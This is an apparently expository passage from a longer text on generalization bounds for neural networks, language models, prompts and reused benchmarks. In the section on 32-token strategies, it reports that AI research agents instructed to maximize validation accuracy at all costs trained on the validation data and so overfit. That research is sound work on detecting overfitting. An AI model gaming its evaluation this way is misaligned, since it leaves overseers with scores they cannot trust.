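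If someone had fixed the second class in advance, its members would have had the same margin as those of the first class. It looks like cheating because its first two terms come from a formula built to fit the data. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, so calling a hypothesis simple means little until we know the language.

The prior can depend on some of the data if the bound is computed only from the rest. A researcher might train a network on half the images, give short descriptions to networks close to the result, and compute the bound from the other half. Lotfi and colleagues warn that such a bound may explain very little. If all the learning happens on the first half, the second half is just a test set, and the bound doesn't show why the network did well on it.

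### Distributions over hypotheses

A *PAC-Bayes bound* extends the weighted bound from one hypothesis to a probability distribution Q over hypotheses. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The predictor draws a new hypothesis from Q for each input. Q is called the *posterior* and may depend on the data, while the prior P may not. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

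where both averages are over hypotheses drawn from Q. The term KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws, and measures how far Q has moved from the prior. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, credit the theorem to McAllester and this tighter form to Maurer.

If Q equals P, the data have had no influence and the divergence is zero. If Q always picks the same hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the weighted bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) points out that the match isn't exact, because of the extra ln(2√n). At n = 50,000, this term adds about 6 nats, or 9 bits.

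Adding up failure probabilities one hypothesis at a time does not work for continuous weights, so the proof takes another route. For each hypothesis, let f(h) be n times the KL divergence between its training error and its true error. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, the expected value of e^(f(h)) is at most 2√n. The average of e^(f(h)) over the prior therefore has the same limit on its expected value, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. The *change of measure inequality* then says that, for every Q,

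average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^f under P).

One application of Markov's inequality thus covers every Q at once. The stated bound follows because the KL divergence is convex and is at least twice the squared difference between the errors. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes the result as generalizing the union bound to any set of parameters, finite or continuous.

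### Why a range of weights costs fewer bits

The divergence KL(Q‖P) equals the average of ln(1/P(h)) under Q minus the *entropy* of Q, which measures how widely Q is spread. If 1,024 hypotheses have equal weight under P and perform equally well, spreading Q evenly over them makes the divergence 10 bits smaller than putting all of Q on one. Lotfi and colleagues explain the reduction by imagining a sender who may transmit any one of the 1,024. The sender can use the choice to carry a separate 10-bit message, so those bits shouldn't count towards the hypothesis's description length.

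Suppose the prior for one network weight is uniform between −1 and 1, and every value between 0.2 and 0.7 works equally well. The good range is a quarter of the whole, so specifying it takes two bits, however precisely the computer stores the weight. Specifying one exact 32-bit value would take 32 bits.

Even two bits per weight is too many for a large network. With a million such weights and 50,000 examples, the margin is 372 percentage points. If the weights vary independently over equally wide ranges, each must be free to vary over about 90% of its prior range to bring the margin below 100 points.

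Spreading Q also deals with many of the duplicates that made the shell sum useless. In the fully connected network that always predicts "cat", 1,730,048 of the parameters have no effect. Under a uniform prior over all settings, specifying every parameter exactly takes 55.5 million bits. If Q leaves the irrelevant parameters free, the description takes only about 164,000 bits, nearly all of them to set the 5,120 output weights to zero. A prior designed to give constant predictions a short description could reduce this to a few bits.

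### Why random labels do not rule out this bound

Because Inception can fit random labels, no margin that depends only on the class, n and δ can be useful. The weighted margin also depends on the network that training returns, so it can be small for a network that has learned a pattern and large for one in the same class that has memorized noise.

The second network must have a long description. There are 10^50,000, or about 2^166,096, ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes. As with the coin-toss labels earlier, the chance that at least one network with a description of at most k bits fits random labels is therefore at most 2^(k − 166,096). A network that fits them all will almost certainly need about 166,000 bits, or 21 kB, under any code fixed in advance. At that length the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network that does no better than guessing on new images.

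The true labels can take fewer bits than this because they follow patterns in the images. Lotfi and colleagues compared true and shuffled CIFAR-10 labels by restricting training to a limited number of random directions in weight space and then rounding the result. Their networks could not fit the shuffled labels with too few directions, and with enough directions to fit them, the compressed network was larger than the training data. The bound for shuffled labels was 100% at every setting they tried, while the method gave bounds below 100% for the true labels.

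Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which such large networks are simple. Wilson argues that description length is such a measure and was available all along. It can be used to certify that a network generalizes, but researchers still dispute whether it explains why. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that a network has to be compressible to generalize. Nobody can compute the shortest description, so a large compressed file may also mean only that the compression method missed a shorter one.

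## Guarantees computed for compressed neural networks

To get a useful bound from a network's short description, researchers must first find that description. Since 2017, they have found descriptions short enough to give useful bounds for digit classifiers, then for photo classifiers and language models. By July 2026, the bounds for one fine-tuned language model were within 6 to 11 percentage points of its measured accuracy. But nearly all these bounds apply to a compressed model, which usually performs worse than the original.

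### Image classifiers

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first bounds below 100% for networks with far more weights than training examples. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and simplified the task to telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They trained one network with about 471,000 parameters on 55,000 images. Its test error was 1.8%, while the finite-class bound at 32 bits per parameter is about 975%.

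Dziugaite and Roy applied a PAC-Bayes bound to a noisy version of a trained network, which draws every weight from a normal distribution each time it makes a prediction. Wider distributions take fewer bits to specify but cause more mistakes, so they used gradient descent to find the centres and widths that made the bound smallest. They centred the prior on the random weights from which training had started, which do not depend on the data. A weight that training had barely moved therefore added little to the length of the description.

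The divergence from the prior was 5,144 nats, equivalent to a file of about 930 bytes. The bound on the noisy network's test error was 16.1%, while the measured error was about 3.4%. A network with five times as many parameters had a bound of 22.3%, so the bound grew much more slowly than the network. Training the smaller network on random labels raised the divergence to about 201,000 nats and made the bound vacuous.

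*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reports an error bound of 96.5% on ImageNet for a network trained and compressed by an ordinary procedure. Guessing among the 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%. The paper describes its bounds as far from tight and discusses what better compression would achieve. If a network classified 90% of the training images and 70% of the test images correctly, and compressed to 30 kB, about a tenth of the size the researchers had reached, the KL inequality would limit its error to just under 32%, close to its test error of 30%.

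In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further by training only along a limited number of random directions in weight space. A seed regenerates the directions and the starting weights, so the file needs only one number per direction. The researchers rounded each number to one of a few values, which they adjusted during training, and gave common values shorter codes. The table compares their bounds on the error rate with the best earlier ones.

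| Data set | Guessing | Best earlier bound, prior fixed without data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed without data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten digits) | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90% | 49.1% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 90.0% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

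The 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 is close to Inception's test error, but most of the learning happened while training the prior. When Lotfi and colleagues tested the network at the centre of the prior on the remaining training images, Hoeffding's inequality gave bounds at least as good as the data-dependent bounds in earlier work. The 58.2% bound is the better measure of what compression alone had achieved.

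### Bounding the loss on each token

Language models predict text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Their usual loss is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gives equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, so any bound above that is vacuous.

This loss has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily close to zero, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one. Researchers therefore mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in its vocabulary, which gets a small weight α. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α). For V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the limit is 13.1 nats, and the mixing adds at most 0.11 nats to the loss on any token. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the range of the loss.

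Tokens are also not independent, since "Los" makes "Angeles" much more likely. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) avoided this problem by treating each document, or each chunk of 1,024 tokens, as one example. For a heavily compressed version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it bounded the loss on chunks at 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. It also bounded how often the model's first choice of token is wrong, at 96.17%. Without compression, the bound on the loss was 65.37 bits per token.

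A training set has far fewer documents than tokens, so these bounds, which count each document as one example, required extreme compression, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) showed how to count every token as an example. For each token, they take the average loss the model would have if the token were redrawn many times after the same preceding text, and subtract the model's actual loss. This difference is zero on average whatever the preceding text, so the running total of the differences is a *martingale*.

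Hoeffding's proof uses independence to separate the factors of a product. For a martingale, we can instead hold the earlier text fixed and average over only the last token, which bounds the last factor. Repeating this step for each earlier token bounds the other factors. The result, *Azuma's inequality*, has the same form as Hoeffding's, with the number of tokens in place of n.

With so many more examples, ordinary compression is enough to give useful bounds. Lotfi and colleagues obtained them for versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter model LLaMA2-70B that store each parameter in only a few bits. They used a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 17 per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter and α = 0.1, the margin is about 3.6 bits per token, while guessing at random among the model's 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 15 bits.

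The bound covers a narrower kind of generalization than the bounds for images. It limits the loss on next tokens redrawn after passages from the training text, but not the loss on new passages. It still detects memorization, because a model that had only memorized the text would do badly on redrawn tokens. Lotfi and colleagues also found that an estimate of the bounded quantity was 97.9% correlated with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. This is weak evidence, since larger GPT-2 models are better at almost everything.

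### What each parameter costs

Azuma's inequality assumes that the losses vary as much as their range allows, just as Hoeffding's does. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* uses a measure of how much they actually vary. The true average loss after a given passage is unknown, so the proof compares each loss with the loss that the model's own predicted probabilities imply. The resulting bound is

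average loss on redrawn tokens ≤ training loss + C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C).

Here C is the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term for δ. Σ measures the variation in the losses and levels off near 0.27 as the models grow. The last term accounts for the increase in loss from mixing in uniform guessing. A larger α lowers the maximum loss but raises the loss on good predictions, and the best choice is α = C/(1 + C).

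The paper considers *compute-optimal* training, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing and uses about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes b bits, C is 0.693·b/20 for a model of any size. The ratio of training data to parameters explains much of why language models have useful bounds when image classifiers of similar design do not. The small Inception network had 33 weights for each training image, while a compute-optimal language model has about 20 training tokens for each weight.

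The table shows the two largest terms at this ratio, for a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Bits per parameter | C (nats per token) | C·ln V | √(2C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.11 | 12.0 nats | 1.49 nats |
| 16 | 0.55 | 6.0 nats | 1.05 nats |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1.5 nats | 0.53 nats |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.38 nats | 0.26 nats |

At 32 bits, the penalty alone exceeds the 10.8-nat loss from guessing. At 4 bits, all the terms add up to about 2.1 nats, while Azuma's inequality gives about 3.4.

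In the paper's example, a model with 3 bits per parameter has a training loss of about 2 nats and a total penalty of about 1.8, including 0.1 for rounding the weights. The bound is the sum, about 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 14%, compared with 2% for a loss of 3.8 nats and 0.002% for guessing. The guarantee is therefore far better than guessing but well short of the model's measured performance.

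The researchers tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. They stored each weight in 4 bits and left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not work after rounding. The bound improved with model size because the larger models had lower training losses, their losses varied less, and rounding degraded them less. The largest penalty, C·ln V, stayed the same because every parameter still took 4 bits.

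### Describing a model by how it learned

A file of rounded weights takes at least one bit per parameter, even if the model has learned almost nothing. *Prequential coding* avoids this minimum by describing the training data instead. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the model's predictions, both train on that batch, and they repeat with further batches until the receiver has the trained model. But most of the bits describe accidental details of the text, such as a character's name, which hardly affect the model. In one set of tests on models with 100 million parameters, this code was longer than the uncompressed weights.

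In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) removed most of this overhead by letting the model generate its own training data. The sender and the receiver again share an untrained model (the *student*), a training rule and a random seed. The sender also has a *teacher*, a second model that trains on real data.

At each step, the student uses the seed to generate a numbered list of candidate batches of text. The sender picks one using a rule that makes the picks follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its number. The receiver regenerates that candidate from the seed, and both sides train their copies of the student on it. The receiver ends up with exactly the same student as the sender without ever needing the teacher.

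The number of bits depends on how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. Suppose each batch is 1,000 coin tosses, and the student gives heads a probability of 50% while the teacher gives it 75%. Encoding a particular batch takes 1,000 bits with the student's probabilities and would take about 811 with the teacher's. If any batch typical of the teacher will do, picking one takes about 189 bits, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions, plus at most about 20 bits of overhead. Once the student also gives heads a probability of 75%, a batch takes only a few bits.

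Qiu and colleagues shorten the code further by occasionally resetting the teacher to a copy of the student. The teacher then trains on real data until it regains its previous performance, and usually ends up closer to the student than it was before the reset.

Finding the right candidate is impractical, because in the coin example the sender would have to search about 2^189 batches. But the bound only requires a short code to exist, and nobody has to transmit it. The researchers therefore sample text directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computing as ordinary training. They prove that the actual code length stays close to this sum, and estimate the difference at under 1% for a model with 100 million parameters.

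Most surprisingly, Qiu and colleagues found that larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones at the same loss, in tests on ordinary web text with models of up to a billion parameters. Groups of up to eight models that average their predictions showed the same pattern. Larger models learn more from each batch, so they need fewer corrections from the teacher. This undermines the assumption that more parameters mean a more complicated model, although the comparison partly reflects the extra computing that a larger model uses to decode its description. Qiu and colleagues think that smaller models could also have shorter descriptions if the sender and the receiver did more computing.

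In compute-optimal training, the code takes roughly one bit per parameter, and less for larger models. For models with up to a billion parameters, the resulting bounds were the best available in July 2026. They were tighter than the bounds 4-bit storage would give, even if rounding the weights did not worsen the model's predictions. For a model with 247 million parameters on text split into single characters, the penalty was 0.26 nats per character. Guessing uniformly among the 96 symbols gives a loss of 4.6 nats per character.

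The same code also detects memorization. When the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its description grew faster. The bound was lowest after about one pass through the data. The code could be improved, because its length can only increase during training, even if the student forgets some of what it learned.

### Fine-tuning stored in less than a kilobyte

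A description of a fine-tuned model needs to specify only the change from the original weights. The description language can include the original model, whose billions of parameters then add no bits. Zhu and colleagues used this to compute bounds for Qwen3.5-4B after reinforcement learning on maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

A teacher was first trained with LoRA, which still changes too many numbers for a useful bound. A student was then trained from the same original model, but it could adjust only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. Each number controls the strength of a fixed random change to the weights. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher guided it token by token. Training the small set of numbers directly by reinforcement learning worked much less well, lowering the bounds on accuracy by 15% on average.

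Finally, the researchers rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, or at most 1 kB. The description includes the five values and 4 bits to identify the number of values, since they had tried ten options for that number.

A language model samples its tokens at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Zhu and colleagues draw all the random numbers separately from the model, which makes each answer a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the weights. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to both the questions and the random numbers. The table shows the margins from their formula at δ = 0.05, with 64 answers to each of 4,096 sampled questions.

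| Subject | Training tasks | Description length | Margin below the student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

About 2.2 points of each margin come from measuring accuracy on a sample of the training tasks instead of all of them. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the original model's measured accuracy, so the bounds show that fine-tuning taught the student something that carries over to new tasks of the same kind.

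The compressed student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and it lost 6 to 11 points in every subject except database queries. In those subjects, the guaranteed accuracy is roughly twice as far below the teacher's accuracy as below the student's.

The bounds also assume that the original model does not depend on the sampled tasks. The maths questions come from a collection published in 2024, two years before Qwen3.5, so Qwen3.5's developers may have trained on some of them. If they did, the student could do well on those questions because the original model had memorized them, and the description of the fine-tuning would not include that memorized information.

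### From the compressed model to the original

A guarantee for a compressed network may not matter to someone who plans to use the original. Dziugaite and Roy's bound applies to a noisy network with nearly twice the test error of the one they first trained, and the bounds from requential coding apply to the student. A compressed model can generalize even if the original does not, because compression may have removed the part that memorized the training data.

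Bazinet and colleagues proposed a way to extend the guarantee in February 2026. If two classifiers give different labels to 3% of inputs, their true errors can differ by at most 3 percentage points, because one can be right where the other is wrong only if their labels differ. Therefore

true error of the original ≤ true error of the compressed model + rate of disagreement.

An ordinary bound limits the first term on the right. Measuring the second requires new inputs from the same distribution but no correct labels, since it depends only on whether the two models agree. Both models must be fixed before their disagreement is measured. An exact binomial calculation then gives an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, however large the original network is.

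The researchers tested this on an MNIST classifier and on ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured disagreement on held-out training data, about 9,000 images for CIFAR-10, without using the labels. The second model, or *surrogate*, did not have to be a compressed copy of the original. The table gives bounds on the original network's error at 99% confidence.

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
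|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Noisy network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Measured test error of the original | 0.5% | 5.8% |

For comparison, a bound based on the size of ResNet18's weights gave an error limit of about 4 × 10^21 percent.

The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a bound of 20.2% on its own error, so disagreement between the two networks added about 15 points. The surrogate's description took only about 30 bytes, but it started from a network already trained on half of the data, and the changes those bytes describe barely improved it. The best bound in the table comes from evaluating a surrogate on an ordinary test set. These results show that a guarantee can be transferred from one network to another, but they explain little about why either network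 generalizes.

If the 9,000 images had labels, a surrogate would be unnecessary. A test error of 5.8% on that many images guarantees a true error of at most about 6.6%, compared with 17.4% using the best surrogate. The surrogate method is useful when new inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive. For the loss that language models use, Bazinet and colleagues also need labelled examples to measure the disagreement, so the method loses its advantage over an ordinary test set.

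They also trained surrogates to imitate two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained the surrogates on the same unlabelled reviews they later used to measure the disagreement, so the description length had to enter the bound twice. For a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose test loss was 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, whose test loss was 0.010.

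Measuring disagreement can also show how much compression harms accuracy when neither the original nor the compressed model has a useful bound. For both language models, Bazinet and colleagues found a version with 4-bit weights whose true error differs from the original's by at most about two percentage points.

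## Small classes: prompts, model selection and reused test sets

The finite-class bound gives useful numbers when researchers use the data only to choose among a few candidates. A researcher who uses 10,000 held-out images to pick the best of 100 trained networks gets an error margin of about two percentage points, however many weights the networks have. The calculation gets harder when earlier scores influence later models, because the class must then include every model the researcher could have reached. The margin can still stay at a few points if the feedback is limited or the final choice has a short description.

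### Choosing among finished models

Suppose the researcher trains the 100 networks on the same images with different settings, such as different learning rates, and only then tests them on a *validation set* of 10,000 other images. The class contains just these networks, so |H| = 100. With 95% confidence, the true error of the best-scoring network is at most 1.9 percentage points above its validation error. The number of weights in each network does not affect this bound because the researcher did not use the validation images to set them.

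The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images. With that many, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound allow about 550 models if every measured accuracy must be within one percentage point of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculates the binomial probabilities exactly for models with a true accuracy of 75.6%, and finds that the same images allow 257,397 models. The variance at that accuracy is 0.18, not much below the 0.25 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for, but the difference greatly increases the number of models because each one is allotted only a tiny share of the 5% chance of error.

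### When earlier scores shape later models

Researchers rarely finish all their models before testing any of them. They look at a score, change the design and test again. Seldin recommends setting aside some fresh data until the final evaluation, or else correcting for model selection.

The correction is to count every model the researcher might have tested. Suppose the same scores always lead to the same next model. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so there are n + 1 possible second models, (n + 1)² possible third models and (n + 1)^(k−1) possible kth models. For 100 tests on 10,000 images, that is about 10^396 models, and the margin rises from 1.9 to 21 points. The log-cardinality term now grows in proportion to k instead of ln k.

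Some of this increase is unavoidable. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best of them typically scores about 51.6%. But a researcher can reverse the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote scores about 60% on the test but is still right only half the time on new questions. It depends on which classifiers scored below 50%, so there are 2^1,000 possible votes and the bound's margin is 18.7 points, less than twice the actual overfitting of about 10 points.

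### One bit of feedback

An evaluator can shrink the class by revealing less about test scores. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a rule for competitions that announces a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), scoring models to a given accuracy with the Ladder takes a test set roughly as large as if the models had been fixed in advance. It is less clear how well the Ladder works when a benchmark has several rankings, since many more submissions can then set a record.

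In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tried a stricter version on AI research agents. Each agent, an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus, edited training code, trained a model and submitted it. The agent received only one bit in reply, indicating whether the model had beaten the agent's previous best on the validation set. The researchers allowed at most 50 submissions and stopped a run after seven improvements.

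The possible models can be counted by considering every list of replies the agent could receive. If the agent's random choices are fixed in advance, each list leads to one particular model, which can be found by giving the agent those replies without using the validation set. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the model that makes the jth improvement depends only on where the other j − 1 improvements fall among the remaining 49 submissions. For the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possibilities, or 24 bits.

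Bertran and colleagues divided the 5% risk of failure equally among the seven improvements and used two-sided margins. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. If the agent had seen exact scores for all 50 submissions, the count would give a margin of about 20 points.

The KL inequality narrows the margins further when accuracy is high. The table shows how far the true accuracy of the last improved model could fall below its validation accuracy in the five classification tasks.

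| Task | Validation examples | Final accuracy | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality | Margin from the KL inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from census data | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.49 points | 1.16 points |
| Synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.35 points | 2.07 points |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.97 points | 0.96 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.10 points | 2.01 points |
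| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 4.70 points | 2.50 points |

Across all the improvements, the KL margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. On held-out examples that the agents never got feedback on, accuracy differed from validation accuracy by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the margins in all five tasks. The intervals hold for every improvement at once, so where two of them do not overlap, the later model has higher true accuracy.

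On held-out data, agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw numerical scores on all eight tasks in the study, which also included language modelling and image generation. The validation scores apparently gave the agents little useful information beyond whether the last change had helped.

### Why reused benchmarks overfit so little

Most benchmarks have no such protection. Thousands of researchers have seen exact scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and built on each other's best models. To find out how much overfitting this had caused, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

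Later models lost less accuracy on the new test images than earlier ones did. Overfitting to the old images would have hurt later models most, because their designers had seen more scores. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the era of deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the models' ranking barely changed.

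Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images. They made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how often crowd workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2 points higher on the version with the most agreement and 12 points lower on the version with the least. The bounds do not cover such a change of distribution.

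The experiment cannot rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. A study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions provides better evidence on that point, because the organizers had kept back test data from the same distribution. It found little sign of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that the models are similar, so the union bound counts much the same risk repeatedly. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 62%. With this much similarity, the validation set can support about four times as many models chosen in advance. But this is only two extra bits, compared with the thousands of bits in a long record of exact scores. Similarity could help more if the models that researchers might have reached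 fall into a few groups of near-copies, but we can't tell whether they do from the 66 published models.

Another explanation is that successful designs have short descriptions. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine an expert who knows everything discovered before the test set existed and nothing since. A model's description is whatever this expert needs to reproduce its result. The expert has the training data, so the description gives the recipe for training the weights and omits the weights themselves. For ImageNet, "train with momentum 0.9" is enough, since momentum predates the dataset, but the description has to spell out batch normalization, which researchers may have adopted later because it raised scores on benchmarks like ImageNet.

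Arora and Zhang wrote such a description for ResNet-152, a prominent ImageNet model. The description was between 426 and 1,032 bits long, depending on how they measured English text and whether they treated the recipe of an earlier network, AlexNet, as already known. The model's measured error was 4.49%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses. The bound on its true error was between 7.39% and 9.49%. This bound limits only overfitting to the test images and does not explain why a network trained this way does well on new images.

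### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

The expert in this argument is imaginary, so Arora and Zhang had to estimate what the expert would understand. Bertran and colleagues replaced the expert with an AI agent. They first let one agent search for better models using numerical scores, for up to several hundred rounds. Another agent then summarized the strategy behind each improved model in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent trained its own model from this summary and the training data, without access to the validation data or the first agent's code.

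In 38 of 41 cases, the new model came within 5% of the original's validation result or beat it. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Fresh agents given a blank summary did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. For a language model with about 30 non-standard design choices, the summary needed more than 8 tokens, and 16 were enough.

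The 5% tolerance is relative and loose. A model with 94% accuracy passes if its copy reaches 89.3%, although the copy makes nearly twice as many mistakes. The formal guarantee is also weak. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and all summaries get equal weight, the margin for a 32-token summary is 19 percentage points with 5,000 validation examples and 6 points with 50,000. The guarantee also applies to the copy, not to the model that the first agent found.

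Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs and letting them read the validation examples. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, so the test detected every case of overfitting. They also failed on 6 of the other 64. The overfitting was blatant, however, and a subtler form, such as a lucky choice of learning rate, might fit into a short summary.

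Claude also differs from Arora and Zhang's expert because its training data include information about research published since these benchmarks appeared, which may indicate which recipes do well on the public CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers split those same images at random into validation and held-out halves, so this information would raise the results on both halves and leave no gap between them. The synthetic gene data avoid this problem. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that memorized validation data would bypass their limits, and suggest using data collected after the model's training.

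Automated search can overfit even without such blatant misuse of the data. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested programs that automatically improve AI agents. One of them, GEPA, made strong gains on an initial set of tasks, but these gains carried over weakly or became losses when new tasks arrived.

### Prompts as a finite class

A prompt is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so prompts of limited length form a finite class. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, turns images and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for an image and its caption. To build a classifier, a user writes one prompt for each image category, such as "This is a dog". CLIP assigns each image to the category whose prompt matches it best.

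If each of K labels has a prompt of L tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(LK) possible classifiers. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so for ten labels with ten tokens each, the logarithm of the number of classifiers is about 1,081 nats. With 50,000 labelled images, this gives a margin of 10.4 percentage points. CLIP's weights don't add to the number of classifiers because the user does not change them.

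*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) simulates an overeager user with a program that tries every possible next token in a prompt and keeps the one that most reduces the training error. It computes the bound first with equal weights on all prompts, then with a prior that weights each prompt by the probability the language model LLaMA-7B assigns to it. The table shows the results for the larger of the paper's two CLIP models. The ImageNet prompts were handwritten for earlier work.

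| Data set | Training error | Test error | Bound with equal weights | Bound with language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| Office-Home | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

For comparison, the best bounds for compressed networks with a prior chosen without data were 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and about 93% on ImageNet. When the researchers randomized some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the prompts' training accuracy fell along with their test accuracy, as expected of a small class. Inception, by contrast, could fit any labels.

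A classifier with a tighter bound can have a higher test error. With 20 CIFAR-10 images per class, Akinwande and colleagues found prompts with a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%. A linear classifier they trained on CLIP's features for the same images had a test error of 3.8% but a bound of 259%.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, improved the prior for small data sets by first giving the language model a sentence about the task. They searched for a prompt that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech, using between 150 and 300 labelled comments, and chose prompts by their bounds. After a sentence about hate speech detection, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" has a negative log-probability of only 17 nats. Its error bound was 46.8%, at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%. Without that sentence, the best bound from the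 search was 88.2%. The 46.8% bound is barely better than random guessing, but the finite-class bound with equal weights would be far worse for so few examples.

Long prompts lose this advantage. With equal weights, a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 10,800 nats to specify, which gives a margin of 74 points on 10,000 examples. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that prompts generalize when the examples greatly outnumber the tokens, and that a prompt about as long as the data set can fit the examples but fail on new ones.

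Like the bounds for fine-tuning, these bounds all require that the pretrained model has not learned from the examples used to choose the prompt. Akinwande and colleagues could not check this because OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training data, although OpenAI's analysis found that overlap with test sets had little effect. Even if there were no overlap, the bound would explain only why choosing a prompt causes little overfitting. The class contains good classifiers because CLIP learned useful features from a vast number of images, and the bound does not explain why those features work on new images.

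## Why training finds models that generalize

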